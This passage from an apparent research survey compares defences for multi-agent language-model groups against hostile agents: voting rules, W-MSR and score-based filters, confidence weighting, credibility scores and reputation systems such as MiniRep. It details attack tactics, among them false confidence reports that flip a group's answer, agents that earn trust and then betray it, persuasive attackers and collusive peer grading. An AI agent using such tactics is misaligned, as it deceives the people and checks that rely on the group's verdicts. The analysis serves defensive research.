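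A group could also vote first and discuss only if the votes are split. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested this on 300 multi-step reasoning questions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, discussion corrected the result of a three-way vote on 47 questions and made a correct result wrong on 37. On the 74 questions where all three first answers differed, it corrected 16 results and made 2 wrong. Discussing only those 74 questions gave an accuracy of 45.0%, compared with 43.7% for always discussing and 40.3% for always voting, although the gain over always discussing was too small to be conclusive.

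This policy would expose the agents to persuasion less often, but it has two weaknesses. A hostile member can help create a split with its own vote. The group would also never discuss a unanimous mistake, and 17 of the 47 corrections were on questions where the first votes had been unanimous.

Agents can also re-examine their own answers without reading one another's messages, which gives a hostile agent no opportunity to persuade the others. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared discussion with a procedure in which each of ten agents re-examined its own answer. Discussion was no more accurate and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

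Neither approach selects the right answer when only a minority of agents give it. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's discussions, the share of questions for which at least one agent had produced the right answer was up to 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the vote got right.

Most of this evidence comes from small models and exam-style questions. Qian (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* that newer models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, ended with their first choice in 92–97% of comparisons on opinion questions. An early vote would change little on such questions. Early voting is less suitable when agents hold different information. Qian notes earlier work in which debate clearly helped a judge who couldn't see an article the debaters had read.

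### Counting free-text answers

Votes are easy to count when agents choose between A and B. If they answer in their own words, the group also needs a way to tell which answers are the same. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives this task to a language model with strict instructions. Abbreviations, spelling variants and equivalent phrases count as the same answer, but answers that differ in a name, date or number, or that only partly overlap, do not.

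Mistakes in grouping the answers can cancel the protection of a majority vote. Suppose five honest agents agree, but the judge sorts their answers into groups of two, two and one. Two hostile agents who give the same answer then tie for first place.

Xu and Ounis tested whether a group can certify agreement in meaning as well as in verdict. For each climate claim, ten GPT-4o-mini agents, two of them hostile, voted on whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and gave their reasons. The system certifies a verdict if at least 2F+1 agents sign it, where F is the number of hostile agents. Here that means five signatures, at least three of them honest. If the reasons are also similar enough, as measured by an encoder, the certificate covers them too. If no verdict gets enough signatures, the system gives none.

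A valid certificate could still carry a verdict that most honest agents had not chosen. On one claim, five honest agents voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". The two hostile agents also voted "support", and a fixed tie-break rule settled the 5–5 tie as "support". Xu and Ounis propose making no decision on a tie, which lowered the share of claims decided from 90% to 88%. Requiring a lead of more than F votes, which guarantees that the verdict has the most honest support, lowered it to 72%. When the hostile agents could read the honest answers before voting, this stricter rule decided 64% of claims.

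Checking the reasons didn't let the group decide any more cases with the same guarantee. To guarantee that a majority of the honest agents gave similar reasons, more than (n + F)/2 of the n agents must give them, which means at least seven out of ten. But if seven agents share a verdict, at most three can oppose it, so it already leads by at least four votes and passes the simpler test.

With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest answers wrongly, the encoder also caught only 0–8% of hostile agents that voted with the honest majority but gave corrupted reasons. A simple comparison of the words used caught 38–80%, although Xu and Ounis did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. The encoder caught so few because honest agents explained the same verdict in very different ways, so the corrupted reasons did not stand out.

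Shorter answers largely removed that variety. In a smaller test with eight claims, Xu and Ounis compared free-text reasons with answers of at most six words. With the short answers, the typical distance of an honest answer from the centre of the honest group fell from 0.430 to 0.020, while the typical hostile answer stayed at about 0.68. The honest answers were so alike that a program could compare them as plain strings, without an encoder. A group can therefore make its vote more reliable by asking each agent for a short answer in a fixed form, separate from its argument, and counting only the short answers. This protects the verdict, but a hostile agent can still vote with the majority and mislead anyone who relies on its reasons.

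## Filtering messages before an agent takes them in

Filtering acts before a vote, which comes too late if the attacker has already changed the honest agents' minds. In every round, each agent discards some of the replies it has received and revises its answer using only the rest. It does this whether or not anyone is under suspicion, so nobody has to identify the attacker. The hard part is choosing which replies to discard. Researchers have tried ranking them by how extreme they are, by how correct they look to the agent reading them, and by how confident their senders are.

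### Dropping extreme values

The standard filter comes from control theory, where sensors or robots may have to agree on a number although some of them are faulty or hostile. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, describe a rule called W-MSR, short for Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. Each agent assumes that at most F of its neighbours, the agents it hears from directly, are Byzantine. In a fully connected group, this is the same as assuming at most F in the whole group. In each round, an agent does the following:

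1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
2. Of the values above its own, it drops the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F smallest values below its own.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

Suppose F is 1 and an agent holds the value 50. Its honest neighbours send 48, 51 and 53, and a hostile one sends 90. The agent drops 90 and 48. With equal weights, its new value is (50 + 51 + 53) / 3 = 51.3. Without the filter, it would be 58.4.

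If the hostile neighbour sends 52 instead, the agent drops 53 and 48, and the hostile value gets through. But it can do little harm, because an honest neighbour sent a higher one. In general, a hostile value above the agent's own gets through only if the agent has dropped F other values that were at least as high. At most F neighbours are hostile, and one of them sent the value that got through, so at least one of the dropped values is honest. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an honest agent's new value therefore always stays within the range of the honest agents' current values, whatever the layout of the network.

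Hostile values inside that range can still bias the result, as with the trimmed mean. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this limitation for agents that learn by trial and error and share what they learn.

### Why the layout matters

Agents can stay within the honest range and still never agree. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent exchanges values with everyone in its own group and with two members of the other. One group holds the value 10, the other holds 20, and F is 2. Each agent receives two values that differ from its own, so it drops both. No agent ever changes its value, even though none is hostile and the network has plenty of links.

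To rule out such deadlocks, LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a property called robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least r neighbours outside its own group. The network in the example is not 3-robust, because each agent has only two neighbours in the other group. An agent with three such neighbours would have to keep at least one value from the other group, and could then draw its own group towards that value.

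A network with hostile agents needs a larger margin of robustness. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), W-MSR always brings the honest agents to agreement if the network is (2F+1)-robust. If an agent has 2F+1 neighbours outside its group, up to F of them may be hostile and the agent may drop the values of up to F honest ones, which still leaves at least one honest value from outside. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) adds that W-MSR fails on some networks that are only 2F-robust.

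This condition is hard for a small group to meet. A fully connected group of n agents is n/2-robust, rounded up, and no other layout is more robust. Seven agents can therefore be at most 4-robust, which meets the condition for F = 1. Meeting it for F = 3 takes at least 13 agents. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so a smaller group may still reach agreement.

Anand and Pappas tried a similar filter on language-model agents in a network where only some pairs could communicate. They checked that the network met the relevant theoretical condition for up to four hostile agents. Within that limit, the filter added little because the agents usually agreed on a number without it. The filter made a much bigger difference in the fully connected groups described earlier.

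### Self-Anchored Consensus

Written answers have no highest or lowest value to drop. Lee and colleagues therefore have each agent judge how likely every reply is to be correct. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, works as follows:

1. **Answer.** Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1.
2. **Broadcast.** It sends its answer to its neighbours.
3. **Score.** It uses its own model to score each neighbour's reply. A score of 0 means clearly wrong, 0.5 means uncertain and 1 means clearly right.
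4. **Filter.** It finds the replies that score below its own answer and drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. **Revise.** It reads the remaining replies, listed with their scores from highest to lowest, and updates its answer. Its instructions are to prefer replies with high scores but to keep its own answer if it believes that answer is correct.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds. The sender has no part in setting its own score, so it gains nothing by claiming to be certain.

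Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its four neighbours' replies 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. With F = 2, it drops the replies that scored 0.2 and 0.4. Now suppose a hostile agent wrote the reply that scored 0.4, and raises its score to 0.85 by arguing more convincingly. The first agent then drops the replies that scored 0.2 and 0.7. It keeps the hostile reply, now ranked second, and may have dropped an honest one instead.

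The method takes n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds. Each agent makes one call for its first answer, then two calls per round, one to score all the replies together and one to revise its answer. Seven agents and six rounds require 7 × 13 = 91 calls, compared with 49 for an ordinary discussion of the same length. The scoring calls also get longer as agents have more neighbours.

### What the robustness condition guarantees

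Lee and colleagues recommend a network that is (F+1)-robust, where F includes both hostile neighbours and honest but faulty ones. A star network fails this condition for any F of 1 or more, because each outer agent has only one neighbour and could drop its only source of information. Seven fully connected agents meet the condition for F = 3. Some layouts are equally robust with fewer links, which saves computing time because each agent reads fewer replies.

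The condition guarantees two things. First, an agent always has at least one reply left after filtering, and every reply it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gives a reliable agent. Second, even after every agent has dropped F neighbours, information from at least one agent can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, so the group doesn't split into isolated parts.

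Neither guarantee ensures that the agents agree or that they are right. In a fully connected group of four honest and three hostile agents, with F = 3, each honest agent has three honest neighbours and three hostile ones. If an honest agent finds the hostile replies more convincing than its own answer and the honest replies less convincing, it drops all three honest replies and revises using only the hostile ones. Both guarantees still hold, because the replies it kept had high scores and the agent whose information reaches everyone may be hostile. The (2F+1) condition for W-MSR is stricter so that an honest value can survive the filter.

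Lee and colleagues state the first guarantee for every agent, but it can fail for an agent that doubts its own answer. Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.2, a hostile reply 0.3 and every reliable reply 0.9. It keeps the hostile reply, because it drops only replies that score below its own answer. This probably does little harm, since the agent still sees that the hostile reply has a low score. Overconfidence is a more serious problem, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that is sure of a wrong answer may give correct replies low scores, discard them and never recover.

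### Confidence that agents report about themselves

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) present CP-WBFT, a method that relies on the sender's confidence instead of the receiver's judgement. Each agent first adopts the reply of a neighbour that is more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

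In the simpler version, each agent reports its own confidence as a number between 0 and 1, so a single false report can defeat it. Suppose six honest agents correctly answer that a week has 10,080 minutes, with confidences between 0.8 and 0.95. A hostile agent answers 10,800 and reports a confidence of 1.0. In the first step, all six honest agents switch to 10,800. Even if they all refused to switch, the wrong answer would win the second step, because its average confidence is 1.0 and the right answer's is at most 0.95. Adding honest agents doesn't help, as it would in a majority vote, because it can't raise that average above 1.0.

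Zheng and colleagues also built a version that doesn't rely on what agents report. A small classifier reads the numbers that an agent's model computes internally while answering, and estimates whether the answer is right. Its estimates were correct for 84–95% of test answers. These numbers are harder to fake than a report, but the defender needs access to the internals of every agent's model, including the attacker's, which is unrealistic if another company runs the agent.

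With this version, groups of seven were right on every problem even though six of the seven agents were "Byzantine". Those six were weaker models trying to answer correctly, which makes the result less remarkable. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten problems per task, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly. With self-reported confidence, the groups were right on 90–100% of the mathematics problems but on only 20–40% of the questions about safe behaviour.

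### Tests with false confidence

Lee and colleagues compared Self-Anchored Consensus with the self-reporting version of CP-WBFT in groups of seven agents over six rounds, with F = 3. Most groups had four honest agents running a stronger model, two honest agents running a weaker one, and one hostile agent that always reported a confidence of 1.0. The test with GPT-5.6 Sol used four honest agents and three hostile ones. The table shows the results for fully connected groups. The last two columns give the share of questions on which the majority of honest agents ended with the right answer.

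| Questions | Stronger model | Its accuracy before discussion | Self-Anchored Consensus | CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% | 78.0% | 49.0% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 83% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 500 mathematics problems | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 74.6% | 47.2% |
| Five commonsense datasets | Qwen3-4B | 53% | 56.3% | 38.2% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 76.7% | 0.0% |
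| HMMT-25 mathematics competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

CP-WBFT failed badly in every test, as the false-report example suggested it would. Self-Anchored Consensus did about as well in sparser layouts that met the robustness condition. It also held up in a smaller test using GPT-4o mini, with three hostile agents and no merely weak ones, where the honest majority was right on 83–93% of 30 problems, depending on the layout. With nine agents, one of them hostile, the figure was 87–90%.

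But the comparison with CP-WBFT makes the method look better than it is. In most tests, the honest majority ended up within a few points of what a single stronger agent had scored before the discussion. Honest agents in the fully connected group did improve on the 500 mathematics problems, the weaker ones from 42% to 55% and the stronger ones from 68% to 72%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the honest agents began with the right answer to every problem, but their accuracy fell by almost seven points during the discussion. A plain majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by four votes to three at worst.

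Lee and colleagues also did not test the same groups without a defence, so we can't tell how much damage the filter prevented. The attack was probably easy to filter out because the hostile agent repeated a stored reply to a different question, which an honest agent should have little trouble scoring as wrong. It was a much harder test for methods that trust reported confidence than for methods that read the reply. Lee and colleagues list testing only one hostile behaviour as a limitation of their study.

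### Tests with a persuasive attacker

Ju and colleagues provide a harder test by setting the filters against their trained attacker. Groups of four discussed 400 multiple-choice questions for three rounds, three times over. The filters needed some changes to suit this task:

- For W-MSR, the counterpart of an extreme value was an answer with little support. Each honest agent dropped the dissenting reply whose answer had the fewest supporters among the replies it received.
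- For Self-Anchored Consensus, a language model scored the replies, and each honest agent dropped at most one that scored below its own.
- For CP-WBFT, agents did not report their own confidence. The system calculated it from the probability that the sender's model gave to its chosen option, which is harder to fake. Each honest agent then ignored replies from senders less confident than itself.

The table gives the honest agents' average accuracy. The last column shows what share of the accuracy lost to the attack each filter recovered.

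| Defence | No attack | Under attack | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% | – |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% | 48% |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 68.3% | 36.8% | 26% |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% | 16% |

All three filters helped, and none lowered performance by more than about one point when there was no attack. But the best filter recovered less than half of the performance lost to the attack. The attacker had trained only against undefended groups, so an attacker that prepared for a particular filter might do more damage. In the same experiment, training the honest agents to resist persuasion worked much better than any of the filters.

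CP-WBFT did worst under conditions that should have suited it. The attacker argued for wrong answers that its own model usually assigned a low probability, so the attacker's calculated confidence was typically low and honest agents should often have ignored its messages.

### Why plausibility is a weak filter

Self-Anchored Consensus has a more basic problem with persuasive messages. An agent changes its answer when it finds an argument convincing, and it gives an argument a high score for the same reason. The replies most likely to mislead it are therefore among those it is least likely to drop. A higher F doesn't help, because an agent never drops a reply that scores at least as well as its own answer. The filter works best against replies that would probably have persuaded nobody, such as the off-topic ones in Lee and colleagues' tests.

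The problem can get worse as the discussion goes on, because the agent compares each reply with its current answer (the "anchor" in the method's name), not its first one. If it has accepted a wrong answer and finds it convincing, it may start dropping the honest replies that could have corrected it. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a pull towards their first beliefs helps agents recover, but the filter doesn't provide this pull.

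Better scoring could help, since some misleading claims are easy to check. In one of Ju and colleagues' discussions, an honest agent correctly added 1, 2, 3 and 4 to get 10, then accepted another agent's claim that the sum was 12. A scorer that did the addition would have caught this. Lee and colleagues instruct the scorer to solve the problem first but to reply with only a number, so a model that can't reason before it replies can't work through the problem step by step. Letting it write out a solution would make the scores more reliable but the calls longer, and it wouldn't help with questions the model can't solve.

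W-MSR probably did better because its adapted rule ignores the quality of the argument. At the start, a lone attacker is often the only agent supporting its answer, so honest agents drop the attacker's reply however persuasive it is. This protection weakens as soon as one honest agent makes the same mistake or accepts the attacker's argument. The wrong answer then has two supporters, and a filter that drops only one reply can't remove both. Like BlindGuard, the rule can also silence an honest agent when it is the only one with the right answer, though this did little harm in the test without an attacker.

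None of these filters uses a sender's reliability on earlier questions. Even if every agent dropped an attacker's replies on one question, that doesn't count against the attacker on the next unless the group keeps scores across tasks.

### When agents have to coordinate

Ju and colleagues also tested the filters in their number game, where the honest agents have ten rounds to meet at one position. Self-Anchored Consensus made agreement harder even without an attacker, lowering the agents' success rate from 45.8% to 25.1%.

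Ju and colleagues do not explain why, but the game differs from a factual question in that no position is correct in advance, so the scorer has to judge whether a move would help the group coordinate. The method also encourages agents to keep their own answers, but most of them have to move in order to meet. Each agent filters messages separately, so different agents may act on different sets of messages. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* identifies such mismatches as another weakness of independent filtering.

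CP-WBFT instead raised the success rate without an attacker to 71.5%, perhaps because less confident agents followed more confident ones. Neither method helped against the trained attacker, which kept the success rate at about 14% either way.

W-MSR raised the success rate to 23.3%. It did far better against an attacker that merely chose positions at random, raising the success rate from 30.4% to 66.1%. But in a group of four, this version of W-MSR drops the highest and lowest of the three positions an agent receives, along with the messages that came with them, so each honest agent hears from only one other agent per round. That may be enough for choosing a meeting point, but it would leave little of a discussion meant for exchanging arguments.

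## Weighting agents by earned trust

Trust weighting keeps a record of each agent's results and converts it into a number, the trust weight, so that an agent with a poor record has less influence on later questions. A filter that checks each reply separately doesn't take an agent's earlier replies into account. In the opinion model, trust weighting reduces the attention a hostile agent gets.

Some systems use an agent's trust weight only when counting the final answers, so it can't prevent persuasion during the discussion. Others show the weight to the agents next to each message, or use it to decide which agents take part.

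### Credibility scores

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a score between 0 and 1, which starts at a default such as 0.5. After each question, a judge gives the group's answer a reward between −1 for a misleading answer and 1 for a good one. The system then works out how much each agent contributed to the answer and updates its score:

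```
new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)
```

The learning rate η (eta) sets how fast scores change. Suppose η is 0.1 and an agent with a score of 0.5 contributed 40% of a right answer. Its new score is 0.5 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 1) = 0.52. If the answer had been wrong, the score would have fallen to 0.48.

The published examples don't quite follow this formula. In one, the group's answer was wrong, and the score of an agent that contributed nothing to it rose from 0.484 to 0.494, where the formula would have left it unchanged. The numbers fit a version that first subtracts an equal share, 20% in a group of five, from each agent's contribution. In that version, an agent gains by staying out of a mistake, but an honest agent can lose credit after a right answer if it contributed less than an equal share.

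Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a reward among people who earned it together. An agent's Shapley value is the amount the reward changes when that agent joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

Suppose agents A and B are right, C is wrong, and the group earns 1 if most of its members are right and 0 otherwise, including for a tie. If they join in the order A, C, B, then A adds 1, C takes it away by creating a tie, and B restores it. Averaged over all six orders, A and B each add 2/3 and C adds −1/3, which sum to the group's reward of 1.

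If contributions could be negative, the update formula would raise the score of an agent that caused the group to fail, because a negative contribution multiplied by a negative reward is positive. The contribution therefore has to measure only the size of an agent's influence on the answer, whether the agent helped or hurt, which is how Ebrahimi and colleagues describe it.

The Shapley value also requires the reward for every possible subgroup, which means 32 combinations for five agents and over 1,000 for ten. If the agents talk to one another, each subgroup would have to hold its own discussion, so a language model instead reads the transcript and estimates each agent's share. The agents never see these estimates, so they can't adjust their behaviour to them.

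The scores can then affect the group's answer in two ways. A program can turn the answers into vectors, average them using the scores as weights, and choose the answer whose vector is closest to that average. Alternatively, a trusted coordinating model can read the answers and scores and write the final answer.

### A test with three hostile agents out of five

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method mainly on groups of two honest and three hostile agents, all running models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. On grade-school word problems, credibility scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5-7B agents connected by six random links. For Llama 3.2 agents in a chain ordered by credibility, the scores raised accuracy by 20 points to 43%. But the scores lowered accuracy by 7 points for Mistral agents in a chain answering open-ended research questions.

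A plain majority vote did better than credibility scores on the word problems and came second on multiple-choice mathematics and statistics, even though the hostile agents were in the majority and should have won the vote. The hostile agents sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, perhaps because the honest ones persuaded them. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may be more sophisticated.

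The scores also separated the agents less than the idea of earned trust suggests. In the example above, the five scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.51. The two highest added up to less than the other three, so the three hostile agents still held most of the total weight at that point, whichever two agents were honest.

Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed at about 31% with one to four of the five agents hostile, while the simpler methods never exceeded 24%. However, guessing among four options would give 25%.

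### The need for a trusted judge

The method depends on the judge. If the judge gives a high reward to a wrong answer, the agents responsible for it gain influence. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the accuracy of the Qwen agents on word problems fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution shares for a group of five agents.

GPT-4o mini failed as a judge of computer code even with a reference solution and a set of tests, often giving full reward to programs that didn't work. On 50 coding questions, groups with credibility scores were right 12–16% of the time, while a single agent was right 32% of the time before any discussion.

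Judging who contributed what can be just as hard. In the example with the wrong answer, one agent had supported that answer throughout, but the judge gave it only 20% of the responsibility, so its score didn't change. Another agent had started with the right answer and never chose the wrong one, but the judge gave it 40%, and its score fell.

A better judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that having the judge answer the question might then be more effective. Their method makes most sense when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or when the operator learns the right answer later. In the second case, the scores can improve only later answers.

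### Warm-up questions and random checks

The scheme that Abedini and colleagues tested needs known answers for only some of the questions. The system's owner compares each agent's first answer, given before it has read anything from the others, with the known answer. This avoids the problem of dividing credit, because each agent gets a mark for its own work. They tried three versions:

- **Warm-up.** The agents first answer ten questions that don't count. An agent's trust weight is its accuracy squared, so one that gets eight out of ten right has a weight of 0.8² = 0.64. The weights then stay fixed.
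- **Random checks.** Every agent starts at 0.5. The owner checks a random 20% of the real questions and adjusts the weights a little each time. No agent can predict which questions count.
- **Both.** The warm-up sets the starting weights, and random checks continue to adjust them.

During the discussion, each message arrives with its sender's weight. The receiving agents have instructions to make these weights their main consideration. They must rank their peers by trust, add up the weights behind each option and choose the option with the highest total, even if more agents support another. The weights therefore influence the agents' opinions before the final vote.

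The table shows the attack success rate with one attacker, averaged over the three attacker positions and two sets of questions. The first three columns of results are for an ordinary attacker that argues for wrong answers from the start. The last two are for an attacker that answers the warm-up questions correctly and then attacks.

| Model | No trust weights | Random checks | Warm-up | Trust earned first, weights fixed | Trust earned first, checks continue |
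|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Against the ordinary attacker, the warm-up worked well for every model. Random checks worked almost as well for three of them but made attacks on MiniMax-M2.5 somewhat more successful.

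An attacker that first earned trust used the defence against the group. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rate rose to 0.95, compared with 0.09 with no defence. Continuing the random checks lowered it to 0.15, still above the rate with no defence. With these checks, Qwen3-235B ended at 0.08, compared with 0.22 with no defence, while GPT-5 mini ended at 0.35, almost twice its rate with no defence. Averaged over the five models, the combined version had a rate of 0.22 against this attacker, the same as without trust weights.

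Fixed weights are therefore worth using only if few enough attackers earn trust. For GPT-OSS-120B, they lower the rate by 0.07 against an ordinary attacker but raise it by 0.86 against one that has earned trust, so they do more harm than good once about 8% of attackers have earned trust. For Qwen3-235B, the break-even point is about 33%.

Abedini and colleagues describe this attacker as a worst case because it knows exactly when the warm-up ends. They do not report how random checks alone would do against it. Without a warm-up to exploit, the attacker would have to give honest first answers on real questions to gain trust, so random checks alone would be an obvious version to test next.

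### Why earned trust was so damaging

The weights alone probably don't account for a rate of 0.95. Suppose that in a fully connected group of six, the attacker got all ten warm-up questions right and each honest agent got eight. An honest agent then hears from the attacker, with a weight of 1, and from four honest peers, with a combined weight of 4 × 0.64 = 2.56. If those peers agree, they outweigh the attacker.

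The instruction to rank peers by trust may have been the deciding factor, by leading agents to follow whoever ranked highest. It has agents consider who made an argument instead of whether the argument is sound. GPT-OSS-120B resisted the attacker best without trust weights but was harmed most when the attacker had a high weight.

On harder questions, the weights alone can let an attacker match or outweigh the honest agents. If the honest agents get only five of the ten warm-up questions right, each has a weight of 0.25 (0.5 squared), and the attacker counts for as much as four of them. Without the squaring, those four would outweigh the attacker by two to one.

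Ten questions are also too few to measure reliability well. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of getting all ten right and a 12% chance of getting six or fewer. Two equally good agents could therefore end up with weights of 1 and 0.36. Random checks correct these chance differences over time, which is a reason to continue them even if no agent is hostile.

Those checks take time to catch a betrayal. If the owner has a 20% chance of checking each question, an attacker has a 33% chance of getting through its first five attacks without a check, and an 11% chance of getting through ten. If the attacker cares about only one decision, there is an 80% chance that nobody checks that decision. The attacker's weight might fall afterwards, but it would already have achieved its aim.

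### MiniRep: the record and the current answer

Zhang and colleagues designed MiniRep, released in September 2026, to deal with agents that build a good record and then attack. In their example, ten agents must find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven honest agents give the right answer, (3, −1), and three hostile agents with high ratings answer (3, 1). If each honest agent has a weight of 0.3 and each hostile one has 0.8, the wrong answer wins by 2.4 to 2.1.

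MiniRep therefore examines the current answers before it counts them. It gives each answer a quality score, based partly on its agreement with the other answers and partly on the judgement of a small language model trained to recognise correct answers. A second, much smaller network estimates the risk that the answer is an attack. It looks for signs such as attempts to override instructions or false claims that everyone agrees. MiniRep then adjusts the weight from the agent's past record:

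```
current weight = past weight × e^(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk) × penalties
```

If an answer shows no sign of risk but its quality is 0.3 below the median, it keeps e^(−0.9), or about 41%, of its agent's weight. If MiniRep blocks an answer of median quality as suspicious, the answer keeps less than a hundred-thousandth of its agent's weight, however good the agent's record is.

A cap then limits agents that run on the same model, because their agreement is weak evidence. For a group of m such agents, the limit on their total weight is:

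```
highest weight in the group × (1 + 0.15 × (√m − 1))
```

Three copies with equal weights therefore count for at most 1.11 times as much as one copy. MiniRep also chooses only seven of the ten agents for the final count, from at least three different models where possible.

After the answer is fixed, MiniRep updates each agent's record. The measure of an agent's recent quality falls faster than it rises. If an agent's recent quality is 0.8 and it gives an answer of quality 0.2, the measure drops to 0.62, and the agent needs nine answers of quality 0.8 to recover half of that loss. An agent that MiniRep flags as suspicious carries a heavy penalty for at least the next three questions.

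### How well MiniRep worked

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, drawn from seven models, in which up to three agents were hostile. They combined four mixtures of strong and weak agents, four choices of which agents were hostile, and seven kinds of attack, giving 112 attack conditions for each set of 100 tasks. The table compares MiniRep with the best of seven other methods, which is not always the same one. The seven include plain majority voting and reputation systems from online markets and games.

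| Task and measure | No attack: best alternative | No attack: MiniRep | Attack: best alternative | Attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| HumanEval Pro, programming | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| GoEmotions, all emotion labels right | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

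MiniRep succeeded most clearly on mathematics, where it beat every alternative in 84 of the 112 attack conditions. These conditions are not independent, because they all reuse the same 100 problems. When all ten agents were weak, MiniRep scored 35.7% under attack, slightly less than the best alternative.

Without an attack, the results were mixed. MiniRep did about two points worse than a plain majority vote on programming and on the partial-credit measure for emotions.

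The advantage on mathematics also comes mostly from choosing better answers in general. The best alternative under attack was Beta Reputation, which adds up good and bad results. It lost less than one point to the attacks, while MiniRep lost almost five. MiniRep still finished ahead because it scored 11.5 points higher without them. A plain majority vote lost 15.5 points, so even a simple record of past results can prevent much of the damage. But EigenTrust, a reputation system designed for peer-to-peer networks, lost 14 points and ended slightly below the plain vote.

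The diagnostic results also suggest that MiniRep works mainly by recognising bad answers and only partly by recognising attackers. On mathematics, the small language model gave low quality scores to 98% of the hostile answers, but also to about 45% of the rest, many of which may have been wrong. The detector that decides which answers to block caught only about 35% of the hostile ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that behaved honestly for 30 tasks and then attacked on every later one. On programming tasks with seven strong and three weak agents, MiniRep scored 81–82%, the best alternative 78–81%, and a plain vote 45–48%. Three hostile agents could defeat seven honest ones in the plain vote, probably because honest programmers rarely write identical code, so copies of one wrong program had more support than any single correct program.

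In these tests, the agents wrote their answers independently, without discussion, and MiniRep chose among them. MiniRep has therefore not been tested against an attacker like that of Ju and colleagues, which persuades honest agents with good records to give wrong answers. The weights those agents had earned would then add to the support for the wrong answer, and the quality score would also rise as more agents agreed on it. Zhang and colleagues also did not test attackers who know how the screening models work.

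### When agents rate one another

A system with neither a trusted judge nor known answers can ask the agents to rate each other. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, describe such a system. Each agent proposes a solution and the others grade it. The agent's score is an average of these grades, in which graders with a higher reputation count for more. If the score reaches a set threshold, the agent's own reputation rises:

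```
new reputation = old reputation + 0.1 × score × (1 − old reputation)
```

If an agent with a reputation of 0.5 scores 0.9, its reputation therefore rises to 0.545. If the score is below the threshold, reputation falls. The printed formula for the decrease is probably a mistake, because it subtracts less for worse scores, and the text describes the opposite. The system then picks agents with high reputations for the next task, but it also tries agents it has rarely used, in case they are better than their reputations.

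In tests with DeepSeek-R1, good agents gained reputation and poor ones lost it within 30 tasks. With 18 agents to choose from, DRF solved 92.9% of programming tasks, compared with 88.3% for DyLAN, an earlier system in which agents also rate one another.

These results provide little evidence about attackers, because the "malicious" agents were only told to solve tasks badly. Every agent, whatever its ability, was told to grade strictly and accurately. A real attacker could give its allies high grades and honest agents low ones, and Ebrahimi and colleagues criticise DyLAN for being vulnerable to this.

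DRF's weighting offers only limited protection. A grader's influence is proportional to e raised to the power of its reputation, so a grader with a reputation of 0.9 counts only about 2.2 times (e^0.8) as much as one with 0.1. Three graders with very low reputations would still outweigh one with a very high reputation.

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger protection in a system called RAPS. Each agent keeps its own record of every peer, based mainly on messages it has checked itself. It can also ask others about a peer, but it accepts their reports only if it already trusts the source or the report is reasonably close to its own opinion. RAPS measures closeness by dividing the difference between the two opinions by their combined uncertainty. Accepted reports still count for less than direct experience.

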